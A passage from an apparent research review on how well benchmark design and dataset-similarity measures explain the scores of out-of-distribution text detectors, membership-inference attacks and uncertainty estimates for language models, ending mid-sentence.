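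In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used both word overlap and MMD. Their benchmark tests whether classifiers stay accurate on new datasets for the same task. For example, it tests a model trained on SST-2 on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. They calculated MMD from RoBERTa embeddings of equal-sized samples and averaged it over several draws. They say word overlap measures superficial similarity, while MMD mainly measures shifts in meaning. That distinction is doubtful because Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a probe could predict sentence length from RoBERTa's embeddings, so a high MMD between SST-2 and IMDB could reflect length as well as meaning.

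### Which measures predict a loss of accuracy?

Yang and colleagues report that accuracy falls further as the shift between datasets grows. Their clearest example is a task in which models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The best model's score fell from 74 to 38 on the new test set, which they describe as the most different from its training data. But they made that test set from multiple-choice questions in school English exams, so the task may also have become harder. The same model's accuracy on film-review sentiment fell only from 97.3% on SST-2 to an average of 94.7% on the four other review datasets, even though word counts separate two of them, IMDB and Yelp, from SST-2 almost perfectly.

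Ganin and colleagues describe a proof by Ben-David and others that a classifier's error on new data is at most its error on the old data plus the divergence between the two datasets and some further terms. At a divergence of 1.96, this limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the error. A large divergence therefore makes a loss of accuracy possible but doesn't imply one.

For about 130 pairs of datasets, Kashyap and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on one dataset and recorded how far its performance dropped on the other. The table gives the correlation between this drop and some of the measures. Vocabulary overlap measures similarity, so its correlations should be negative.

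| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

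No measure correlates best with the drop in performance on all three tasks (sentiment, tagging and finding names). Measures based on word frequencies do about as well as those based on embeddings, and better on sentiment. The choice of kernel matters enough to reverse the ranking of the two MMD versions between tagging and finding names. Even the highest correlation, 0.716, accounts for only about half the variation in the drops, and the highest for tagging accounts for less than a quarter.

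The sentiment results come from only five datasets, four of product reviews and one of film reviews. The film reviews are harder to classify, even for a model trained on them. A model trained on reviews of baby products scored 93.8% on its own test set and 75% on film reviews, a drop of almost 19 points. A model trained on film reviews scored 82.5% on them, so only 7.5 points of the drop can be attributed to training on baby-product reviews instead.

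*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates the raw drop in performance on new data from the loss relative to a model trained on that data. Across many tasks and models, divergence predicted the relative loss better than it predicted the raw drop, which depended more on whether the new data were harder. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023) found something similar for pretraining data. Similarity correlated with accuracy when task difficulty stayed constant, but in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, the examples a model answered correctly were not consistently closer to its pretraining data.

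Pokharel and Agrawal (2023) ranked the measures differently in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*. Across twelve datasets, Wasserstein distance between embeddings tracked performance most consistently, and Jensen-Shannon did worst. Their evidence is weak because they estimated each similarity from 20 texts per dataset, each correlation covers only three test sets, and the two measures used different embeddings. The sentiment results also look wrong. A model trained on IMDB scored 17% on SST-2, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while other researchers' models transfer well between the two datasets. Reversed labels would explain the low score.

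### Do they predict detection scores?

No published study seems to have systematically tested, for text, whether overlap predicts how well a detector will separate a pair of datasets. Ren and colleagues come closest, because they report both overlap and detection scores for a translation model, with English–French sentence pairs from WMT15 as the ID data. The table gives each test set's percentage overlap with the training data and two AUROCs. Relative Mahalanobis distance is a text's distance from the ID embeddings minus its distance from the embeddings of general web text.

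| Test set | Single words | Overall overlap | Relative Mahalanobis (input) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ID text | 45.4 | 8.3 | – | – |
| Law | 48.8 | 7.7 | 0.389 | 0.392 |
| News discussions, development set | 40.7 | 5.1 | 0.866 | 0.496 |
| News, 2014 | 39.0 | 4.9 | 0.798 | 0.570 |
| News discussions, test set | 39.0 | 4.6 | 0.863 | 0.494 |
| Medical | 33.5 | 4.3 | 0.840 | 0.363 |
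| IT | 35.9 | 4.0 | 0.959 | 0.343 |
| Koran | 32.6 | 2.8 | 0.957 | 0.657 |
| Subtitles | 38.6 | 2.8 | 0.969 | 0.359 |
| Reddit comments | 31.4 | 2.5 | 0.943 | 0.633 |

The legal texts share more single words with the training data than the held-out ID texts do. None of the nine scores that Ren and colleagues tried detected the legal texts as OOD, with AUROCs from 0.355 to 0.511. Ren and colleagues suggest that the surface similarity may have contributed to the failure. The training data may also contain a good deal of official prose, in which case it would be wrong to call the legal texts OOD.

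Across the nine OOD sets, the rank correlation between overall overlap and AUROC is −0.75 for relative Mahalanobis distance, where −1 would mean that AUROC always fell as overlap rose. Without the legal texts, it is −0.65. For perplexity, the correlation is only −0.13. On the five summarisation sets, the AUROC for the plain Mahalanobis distance of the input always rises as overlap falls, from 0.651 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.995 on SAMSum. Overlap may therefore predict the results of some distance-based detectors, but there are few test sets, and the perplexity results show that the relationship doesn't hold for every detector.

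Jaccard similarity, Jensen-Shannon divergence and MMD give the same value whichever dataset is ID, and the proxy A-distance should too, apart from sampling noise. Detector performance, however, depends on which dataset is ID. Perplexity, for example, separated SNLI from MNLI much better when SNLI was the ID set. A symmetric measure can't predict both results, even if it is computed on more data.

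Research on detecting AI-written text offers some indirect evidence. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) measures how often a logistic regression confuses the writing of two language models. This error rate correlated at 0.755 with the share of AI texts that a detector caught when it was trained on one model's writing and tested on the other's. The detectors learn from labelled AI and human texts, so the result is closer to predicting a loss of accuracy than to predicting an OOD score. The paper also averages the two directions of each pair, which hides any difference between them.

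### Topic and style in a single number

Overlap is hard to measure partly because "domain" covers several things. *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024) quotes a common definition of a domain as a distribution over language typical of "a given topic or genre". An overlap measure combines the effects of topic and genre.

Jaccard similarity and Jensen-Shannon divergence can give the same values for a change of topic as for a change of style. Suppose one dataset has the vocabulary "the", "film", "was", "dull". A second dataset, with "the", "soup", "was", "cold", has the same plain style but another topic. A third, with "film", "dull", "lol", "ugh", has the same topic as the first but another style. The first dataset shares two words with each of the others, out of six distinct words in each pair, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.33 for both pairs. If every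 word is equally common in its dataset, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.5 for both pairs. A benchmark of unseen topics should count only the soup dataset as OOD, but neither measure distinguishes it from the slangy film dataset.

Detectors can respond very differently to semantic and background shifts. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues simulated data so that they could vary the overlap in semantic features and in background features separately. A classifier's confidence was the better OOD score when the semantic features shifted most, while a density estimate, the counterpart of perplexity, was better when the background features shifted most.

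Using several measures can show more precisely where two datasets differ. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) checks its OOD test sets by comparing text lengths, the 25 most frequent words, the class labels, and the perplexity of a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. An auditor could also calculate Jensen-Shannon divergence separately for function words and content words. In the soup example, the function words would match exactly and the content words would not overlap at all. On real datasets, this would separate style from topic less cleanly, because some function words vary with topic and some content words, such as slang, reflect style.

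## How far do detection scores fall when both sets come from one source?

Another way to reduce differences in style and format is to take both sides of the test from one dataset. Several papers test the same detectors on cross-dataset pairs and on same-source splits. Comparing the two results within a paper keeps the method and the type of model fixed, although researchers usually have to retrain the classifier for each test. Scores are often much lower on the same-source split, but some detectors do better there, and the best detector on one test can be the worst on the other.

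### One class held out

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large RoBERTa with an extra contrastive loss, which pulls together the embeddings of texts from the same class and pushes different classes apart. With Mahalanobis distance as the score, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.995 across their cross-dataset pairs. For a same-source test, they picked one class of TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups at random as OOD, trained on the remaining classes, and averaged the results of five trials. The table gives the AUROCs for both tests.

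| Method | TREC-10, other datasets | TREC-10, one class held out | 20 Newsgroups, other datasets | 20 Newsgroups, one class held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.981 | 0.737 | 0.946 | 0.764 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.990 | 0.755 | 0.983 | 0.772 |
| Contrastive loss, MSP | 0.976 | 0.641 | 0.909 | 0.746 |
| Contrastive loss, Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.766 | 0.989 | 0.785 |

No method scored as high as 0.80 with one class held out. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the ID newsgroup posts, the best method wrongly accepted 6% of the texts from other datasets and 73% of the posts from the held-out newsgroup.

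The four methods rank in the same order in every column, so on this evidence the cross-dataset test correctly identifies the best method, but it exaggerates that method's advantage. Switching from plain MSP to the best method removes 80% of the wrongly ranked pairs of ID and OOD texts when 20 Newsgroups is tested against other datasets, but only 9% when one newsgroup is held out.

### When the best detector becomes the worst

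Uppaal and colleagues found a case where the ranking changes. They compared a smaller pretrained RoBERTa with three fine-tuned versions of it. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, the pretrained model detected six of seven OOD sets with an AUROC of 1.000 and let no OOD texts through at the usual threshold. The six were SST-2, MNLI, RTE, Multi30K, CLINC and a collection of HuffPost news items. IMDB, the only set of long texts among the seven, was slightly harder, with an AUROC of 0.988 using nearest neighbours and 0.990 using Mahalanobis distance.

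The researchers then split the HuffPost items by category, treating some categories as ID and the others as OOD. The table compares this split with one of the cross-dataset pairs.

| Version of RoBERTa | 20 Newsgroups v. RTE, nearest neighbour | 20 Newsgroups v. RTE, Mahalanobis | News split, nearest neighbour | News split, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.550 |
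| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.922 | 0.945 | 0.924 | 0.887 |
| Extra pretraining on ID text, then fine-tuning | 0.898 | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.876 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 0.923 | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.877 |

(The figures for ordinary fine-tuning on the news split come from the paper's epoch-by-epoch results. The main results table repeats the contrastive row there, digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.)

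The untuned model is the best of the four on RTE and the worst on the news split. Mahalanobis distance did at least as well as nearest neighbours on all eight cross-dataset pairs in the paper, while nearest neighbours did better on the news split with every version of the model. A developer who chose a detector from the 20 Newsgroups results would skip fine-tuning and use Mahalanobis distance. On the news split, that combination has the lowest AUROC of the eight combinations of model and score. At the usual threshold, it accepts 94% of the items from unseen categories, compared with 95% for a random score.

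This reversal in the detectors' ranking matters more than the drop in scores, because anyone who expects new topics from a familiar source would choose the wrong detector based on cross-dataset pairs. If every detector lost the same amount on same-source splits, those pairs would overstate performance but still be a sound way to choose between detectors.

The geometry of the embeddings explains much of the reversal. In the untuned model, the centres of the ID news categories are only about 3 degrees apart on average, and a typical text lies 9 degrees from the centre of its own category. All the news therefore forms one cluster, and an unseen news category falls inside it. After one pass of ordinary fine-tuning over the training data, the centres are 89 degrees apart and a typical text is 34 degrees from its own centre, so texts from an unseen category can fall between the known categories.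 That pass raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC on the news split from 0.816 to 0.927, but lowered it on 20 Newsgroups against RTE from 1.000 to 0.934.

### Detectors that do better on same-source splits

Fine-tuning also reversed the ranking in a broader comparison by Chen and colleagues. They paired datasets for the same task, SST-2 with IMDB and toxic and ordinary comments from Twitter with those from Wikipedia. They tested each pair in both directions, which gave four cross-dataset tests. Their four same-source tests used the news collections HuffPost and AG News, and ROSTD and CLINC, which contain requests to dialogue systems. The table gives average AUROCs.

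| Detector | Another source, same task | Same source, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, untuned | 0.933 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour, untuned | 0.927 | 0.787 |
| Perplexity | 0.743 | 0.610 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 0.723 | 0.885 |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 0.726 | 0.895 |
| MSP | 0.655 | 0.778 |

The first three detectors do worse on the same-source tests, while the other three, which all rely on a fine-tuned classifier, do better. For both distance scores, the untuned model did better than the fine-tuned one in all four cross-dataset comparisons and worse in all four same-source comparisons, consistent with the averages.

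Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the loss of general features, such as length, during fine-tuning. To preserve those features, one method trains only the final classification layer first and then the whole network. It helped most across sources, but on the same-source tests it raised the share of OOD texts missed from 34% to 42%. Features that help detect texts from another source seem to make detection worse when the source is the same.

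The trade-off also appeared with BERT and a larger RoBERTa, but its size depends on how researchers turn a text into a single vector. The main experiments used the embedding of a special token at the start of the text. Averaging the embeddings of all tokens from the first and last layers instead reduced the share of OOD texts that the untuned Mahalanobis detector missed on the same-source tests from 71% to 48%. Across sources, the share rose slightly, from 30% to 36%. The fine-tuned detector still did better on the same-source tests, where it missed 34%, and worse across sources, where it missed 81%.

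One response is to average the Mahalanobis distances from the untuned and fine-tuned models. Chen and colleagues did this after standardising each distance by its mean and spread on held-out ID text. The combined score missed 37% of OOD texts when the ID and OOD sets came from different sources and 36% when they came from the same source. This method needs no OOD examples, but the system has to run two models.

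*Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) reports a different reversal. It compares BERT's ordinary text embedding with features of BERT's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every other token. The method treats tokens as points and places two points closer together when the attention between them is stronger. It links points that lie closer than a threshold, raises the threshold step by step, and records when separate groups merge and when loops appear. The features are a few numbers that summarise this process for each of BERT's 144 attention heads.

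The ID texts were HuffPost items about politics and entertainment. The table gives nearest-neighbour AUROCs.

| OOD set | Attention structure, untuned | Embedding, untuned | Attention structure, fine-tuned | Embedding, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.940 | 0.680 | 0.958 | 0.771 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.551 | 0.947 |
| HuffPost business items | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.884 |

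Attention structure looks far superior when tested on IMDB alone, but it is close to chance on business news from the same source as the ID items. Pollano and colleagues conclude that these features respond to a text's flow and grammar rather than the meaning of its words, and they note that the CNN/DailyMail summaries resemble the ID items in sentence structure and length. Length probably also has a direct effect, since a longer text has more points to link. The experiment didn't compare texts of matched length, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of other structural differences.

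The embedding had the opposite weakness, as it was worse at flagging a familiar subject from another source than a new subject from the same source. It often placed IMDB reviews near entertainment news about films, and after fine-tuning it detected business news (0.884) better than film reviews (0.771).

### Confidence on unseen classes

*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) pairs three same-source splits with three cross-dataset tests. All of its detectors use the confidence of a fine-tuned BERT classifier. The paper's own method adds two kinds of artificial training example. One kind lies between real training texts in the model's representation. The other lies well outside the training data, and the method trains the classifier to have low confidence on it.

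For each of 50 confidence thresholds up to 0.5, they flag the texts below the threshold as OOD and calculate the F-score. Their measure is the average of these F-scores, given here in per cent. Unlike with AUROC, a detector that ranks every OOD text below every ID text can still get 0. If two ID texts have confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 and two OOD texts have 0.80 and 0.85, the AUROC is 1, but the average F-score is 0 because no text falls below any of the thresholds.

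| ID and OOD data | Ordinary BERT | Kong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups: 15 groups v. the other 5 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups v. SST-2 | 21.7 | 63.9 |
| Scientific articles: 100 fields v. 34 others | 23.1 | 35.6 |
| Scientific articles v. AG News | 49.8 | 71.1 |
| Yahoo questions: 8 topics v. 2 others | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Yahoo questions v. Yelp | 13.9 | 29.4 |

The same-source result is lower in all three cases. The gap is especially large on 20 Newsgroups, which means that BERT still made confident predictions for most posts from groups it wasn't trained on. Part of the gap for Yahoo comes from the different shares of OOD texts in the two test sets. The F-score rises with this share, which is 20% in the Yahoo split and 39% in the test with Yelp. A detector that flagged every text would have an F-score of 0.33 on the Yahoo split and 0.56 on the test with Yelp. The difference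 in OOD share can't explain the gap on 20 Newsgroups, where the same-source test has the larger share.

The full method from Kong and colleagues won all six tests, but which of its two parts worked better alone depended on the test. On 20 Newsgroups against SST-2, using only the examples outside the training data gave a score of 55.4, while using only the examples between texts gave at most 43.9. On the same-source split, the examples between texts did better at their best setting, with 7.9 against 6.2. A researcher who tested only on SST-2 could have dropped the part that is better at detecting unseen newsgroups.

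### How much of the drop comes from topic?

A same-source split usually removes many differences in style and format, but it also brings the topics closer together. The drop from a detector's cross-dataset score to its same-source score therefore doesn't show by itself how much surface shortcuts inflated the first score. For example, a newsgroup post on computer hardware is much closer in topic to a post from a neighbouring hardware group than to a film review. Detection would be harder between the two hardware groups than between hardware posts and film reviews, even if the texts in each pair matched perfectly in length and layout.

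Close topics can also limit the highest possible score. Suppose 30% of the posts in a held-out group could just as well have appeared in one of the ID groups, and a detector separates all the others perfectly. Its AUROC would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and no detector could do better. Posts like these may account for some of the shortfall in Zhou and colleagues' one-class tests, because holding out a single newsgroup often leaves closely related groups on the ID side, such as a religion group when atheism is held out.

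Baran and colleagues split 20 Newsgroups into two sets with much more distant topics. They grouped the newsgroups into computing, politics and sport, trained a classifier on the newsgroups within one area, and used each of the other two as OOD. Across the six combinations, MSP's AUROC averaged 0.930 and ranged from 0.898 to 0.957. Nearest neighbours scored between 0.953 and 0.976, and ViM between 0.973 and 0.986.

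These scores are close to those from cross-dataset tests. MSP scored 0.946 in Zhou and colleagues' test of 20 Newsgroups against other datasets and 0.764 with one newsgroup held out. If the papers were directly comparable, most of that fall would be due to the similar topics and little to the shared source.

The results are only roughly comparable. Baran and colleagues used a smaller RoBERTa, and it had to distinguish four or five ID classes instead of nineteen, which could make unseen topics easier to detect. Surface cues may also have remained in their split. The political posts average 407 words, against 219 for computing and 224 for sport, and headers or signatures would differ between areas if the researchers left them in. Even so, a shared source doesn't necessarily lower scores to the levels in Zhou and colleagues' one-class tests.

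Same-source scores also vary widely on news. Three of the papers split the HuffPost collection by category and applied nearest neighbours to fine-tuned RoBERTa models of the same size. The AUROC was 0.924 for Uppaal and colleagues, 0.848 for Chen and colleagues and 0.801 for Baran and colleagues. Uppaal and colleagues kept near-duplicate categories such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side of the split. Baran and colleagues merged similar categories, but they used only headlines, which average ten words and so give a detector little information. The choice of categories and the amount of text can therefore change a score by 12 points even when the source stays the same.

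In Chen and colleagues' four same-source tests, the fine-tuned nearest-neighbour score ranged from 0.759 on AG News to 0.997 on ROSTD, although the average lengths of the ID and OOD sets never differed by more than two tokens. The OOD requests in ROSTD and CLINC are a separate category of unknown requests, not ordinary classes that the researchers held out. They may therefore differ from the ID requests in how people wrote them as well as in content.

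### Separating source from topic

A cleaner experiment would use two sources that cover the same topics, such as news articles and tweets about politics, sport, science and food. Researchers would train on news about some of the topics and then test on three kinds of OOD text: news about the other topics, which changes only the topic; tweets about the training topics, which changes only the source; and tweets about the other topics, which changes both. Training on tweets instead would show whether the result depends on which source is ID, and matching the texts by length would show how much of the source effect comes from length.

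None of these six papers ran the full design, but Baran and colleagues came close with their near and far OOD sets. Their ID set was headlines from seven HuffPost categories. The near sets were headlines from other HuffPost categories and tweets in categories similar to HuffPost's. The far sets were reviews from SST-2, IMDB and Yelp. The table arranges the AUROCs by what changed between the ID and OOD sets.

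| What changed | OOD set | Nearest neighbour | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Other HuffPost categories | 0.801 | 0.742 |
| Mainly source | Tweets | 0.929 | 0.748 |
| Both | Film and business reviews | 0.964 to 0.998 | 0.842 to 0.966 |

Nearest neighbours detected a change of source better than a change of topic, while MSP detected each about equally well. Both methods scored highest when source and topic both changed, as they do in most standard cross-dataset pairs. A fourth group, labelled "distinct", contained texts in languages other than English. Nearest neighbours scored 0.996 on this group and MSP scored 0.951, no better than on the English reviews from IMDB.

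The tweets, however, differ from the headlines in more than source. They average 30 words, three times as many as the headlines. Their categories resemble those of the whole news collection, so some tweets may be about topics outside the seven ID categories. The reviews come from different sources than the tweets, so both source and topic change between the last row and the one above it.

A smaller experiment could isolate the effect of topic similarity on detection scores. Researchers could draw all posts from 20 Newsgroups and always hold out the same computing group as the OOD set. The ID set would contain the other computing groups in one condition and the same number of groups on unrelated subjects in the other. Because the OOD posts would be identical in both, a higher score in the second condition would have to come from the choice of ID groups. Researchers could then compare the lengths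 and headers of posts in the two ID sets to check whether topic was the main difference.

All six papers used models with at most 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The larger-model results mentioned earlier are suggestive but come from different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio did worse on CLINC, a same-source test, than on the 20 Newsgroups pairs, but the in-distribution data also changed, so the drop could be due to the dataset rather than the shared source. Saghir successfully separated sports news from world news, which fits the evidence from 20 Newsgroups that detectors can separate distant topics well even within a single source.

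## What have trivial baselines exposed in other detection benchmarks?

Benchmarks for membership inference have the same weakness as OOD benchmarks, and researchers have audited them more thoroughly. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Texts that were in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. Authors may want to know whether a company trained a model on their books, and evaluators may want to know whether the training data included their test questions.

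A method for this task, called an attack, gives each text a score, and a benchmark measures how well the scores separate members from non-members. The simplest attack uses the model's perplexity, assuming that a model predicts its training texts better than other texts. Perplexity is also an OOD score, so a text can look like a non-member just because it is unusual.

### How a cutoff date separates the two sets

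The sound way to build a benchmark is to set aside a random part of the data before training, so that members and non-members have the same distribution. Few companies release such a held-out set, and many don't disclose their training data, so benchmark builders often collect both sets after a model's release. They take members from older text that the model probably trained on, and non-members from text that the same sources published after the training cutoff.

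WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark from 2023, follows this plan. Its members are Wikipedia texts about events before 2017, and its non-members are texts about events after the start of 2023. A reader can tell from the date that a text about a February 2023 referendum is a non-member for a model trained in 2022, without querying the model.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, measured how well such clues predict the labels in datasets collected this way. They trained a random forest (a vote among many small decision trees) on word counts from labelled texts, without using the target model.

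| Dataset | AUROC of word counts | Some of the most predictive words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32-token excerpts | 0.988 | 2014, 2023, 2022 |
| WikiMIA, 128-token excerpts | 0.994 | 2014, 2023, 2022, was |
| BookMIA, excerpts from books | 0.937 | didn, wasn, upon, hadn |
| Project Gutenberg, whole books | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online, http |
| Project Gutenberg, middle 80% of each book | 0.889 | colored, mediæval |
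| ArXiv, whole papers | 0.690 | mathcal, 2007, 2010, prove |
| ArXivMIA, abstracts | 0.596 | training, mathbb, github |
| StackMIA, questions and answers | 0.612 | magnetic, people, surface |

Years are the main clue in WikiMIA and in the full papers, where they appear in citations. The probe does much worse on abstracts, which rarely contain dates. The words it still uses there suggest that research topics had changed.

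### Blind baselines against published attacks

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compares probes of this kind, which it calls blind attacks, with the best published results on eight datasets. For some datasets, the measure is the share of members caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% or 5% of non-members. A random score would catch 1% or 5% of members, respectively.

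| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers v. one month | Members caught at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month v. the next | Members caught at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
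| LAION-MI, image captions | Members caught at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Members caught at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind attack scores highest in every row, but by less than one percentage point in three of them. Das and colleagues had to rebuild some of the arXiv and Gutenberg data because the originals weren't public, so those comparisons are approximate.

They give three causes for the differences between members and non-members. The first is time. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023 catches 52.3% of members, more than the best published attack. For the arXiv papers, they guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which caught 10.6% of members with no false alarms. Even a one-month gap is detectable. Papers from March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain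 "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a command from the template for a computer-vision conference with a deadline that month.

Another cause is imperfect replication, when the builders can't exactly repeat the process that produced the training data. The Gutenberg dataset, from an earlier paper by Meeus and others, was meant to avoid a time difference, so both sides contain only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg added the members to its website before February 2019 and the non-members later, after it had changed the standard text at the start of each book. For example, links that had ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Without this formatting, a blind attack on the text of the books still caught 16.6% of members at a 1% false alarm rate.

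The last cause is what Das and colleagues call distinguishable tails, where two sets are hard to tell apart on average but a few texts are easy to classify. The non-members in LAION-MI are foreign captions translated into English, narrowed to a subset that a classifier found hard to distinguish from the members. But some of the members, which are original English captions, contain Cyrillic letters or non-breaking spaces, which the translation system rarely or never produced. Each of the five most distinctive characters appears in at most 0.6% of members, so they barely affect an average, but a caption that contains one is almost certainly a member.

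### What a blind baseline proves about an attack

A high score on these datasets isn't evidence of memorisation, because a blind attack can get the same score without using the model. Das and colleagues conclude that existing attacks perform "worse than chance" on them, which is too strong if it means that the attacks detect no membership. A blind attack usually learns from labelled members and non-members, whereas most published attacks use no labels, so a published attack could detect some real memorisation and still score lower than a blind one.

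This matters outside research because authors may want to use such attacks in court to show that a model was trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that an author would need to show that the attack rarely flags texts the model wasn't trained on. Testing it on texts written after the training cutoff can't show this, because those texts differ from the disputed one in more than their membership in the training data.

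Das and colleagues cite an experiment by Duan and others that varied the time gap between members and non-members. Attacks scored higher as the gap grew.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran a broader experiment on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They built a benchmark in which members and non-members have similar word frequencies, the same average length and, where available, similar dates and quality scores. They then made a second version with the same non-members but with members chosen at random, matching only their number and length. Switching to the second version changed the attacks' AUROCs by as much as 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUROC of perplexity rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib, which adjusts the model's surprise for how well the text compresses, fell by 0.31. Surface differences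 can therefore hide a real signal as well as produce a false one, as Saghir's length matching also showed for OOD scores.

### Newer benchmarks

The problem persisted after the warnings of 2024. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, tested more recent datasets and extended the blind approach to images, using features such as colour histograms and texture. They found severe differences in most of the datasets. The blind AUROC was 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, an updated WikiMIA, and between 0.986 and 0.999 on four sets of images. The best published attacks on three of those image sets scored between 0.740 and 0.942.

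The best attack beat the blind baseline on some datasets. It scored 0.640 against 0.577 on WikiMIA-hard, and 0.962 against 0.849 and 0.993 against 0.955 on two sets of texts from a benchmark for image-and-text models. These results are weak evidence of memorisation, since a better blind classifier might match the attacks.

In this audit, the blind attack did barely better than chance on LAION-MI. It caught 1.11% of members at a 1% false alarm rate, whereas Das and colleagues had caught 8.9%. The results probably differ because Das and colleagues examined the captions while Emelyanov and colleagues examined the images, and a blind baseline can find only the differences that its features represent.

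Researchers still use WikiMIA. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) evaluates a new attack on it and two other benchmarks. In *Leak It* (2026), a word-count classifier again separated WikiMIA's two sets, with an AUROC of 0.970.

### Attack scores on randomised splits

The high scores fall when the split is random, as expected if they came largely from differences in the data. The Pile, a public collection of training text, has a random test set. Meeus and colleagues' word-count probe scored between 0.481 and 0.551 on seven parts of the Pile. They also ran 11 attacks on MIMIR, a version of this split without the non-members that overlap most with the training data. The AUROCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.539 across six kinds of text. One of the attacks, Min-K%, which uses only a text's least probable tokens, scored at most 0.530 on MIMIR, compared with 0.74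 on WikiMIA, although the target models were different.

Filtering a random split can make members and non-members easier to tell apart. A stricter version of MIMIR removes any non-member that shares more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data. Word counts then separate members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.860 on computer code, probably because code that passes such a filter is unusual.

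*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the filter by splitting texts according to their order in training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts used before and after a given point have the same distribution. A copy of the model saved at that point has been trained only on the earlier texts. Blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split of the Pile. Six attacks on five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above chance.

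These results show that the attacks rarely detect memorisation of text a model has seen about once, not that language models memorise nothing. Meeus and colleagues also tested attacks on artificial sequences planted in a model's training data. The best attack's AUROC was 0.704 for sequences repeated 1,000 times, and no attack exceeded 0.578 for those repeated 10 times. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) used an attack that takes much more compute because it requires training many comparison models. It succeeded on ordinary pretraining text, but with an AUROC below 0.7 in practical settings.

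The matched benchmark by Shi and colleagues contains the clearest case of real detection. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, word counts scored about 0.52, while the more effective attacks averaged 0.88. Across the whole benchmark, the best attack averaged 0.68.

### Answer length in tests of uncertainty

Tests of whether a language model's uncertainty predicts its errors have a different fault, because both the uncertainty scores and the correctness labels can depend on answer length. These tests label each answer as correct or incorrect, usually automatically. The AUROC is then the probability that a random correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a random incorrect one.

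Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris". ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, balances the share of the reference found in the answer (1 out of 1) against the share of the answer found in the reference (1 out of 6). The result is 0.29, below the usual pass mark of 0.5, so the correct answer is marked wrong. An uncertainty score based on the total probability of the answer also tends to indicate more uncertainty for longer answers. The uncertainty score then appears to have predicted an error, but both results are due to the answer's length.

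*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets with four models. It compared seven ways of marking the answers, with everything else unchanged, and included answer length as a trivial uncertainty score. Length was competitive with the real methods when marking relied on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when another language model judged the answers. Human ratings of 450 answers agreed best with the language-model judges, which suggests that much of length's apparent success came from marking errors.

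Their analysis also explains why random marking errors do less harm. Let p be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and q the share marked incorrect that really are incorrect. If the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

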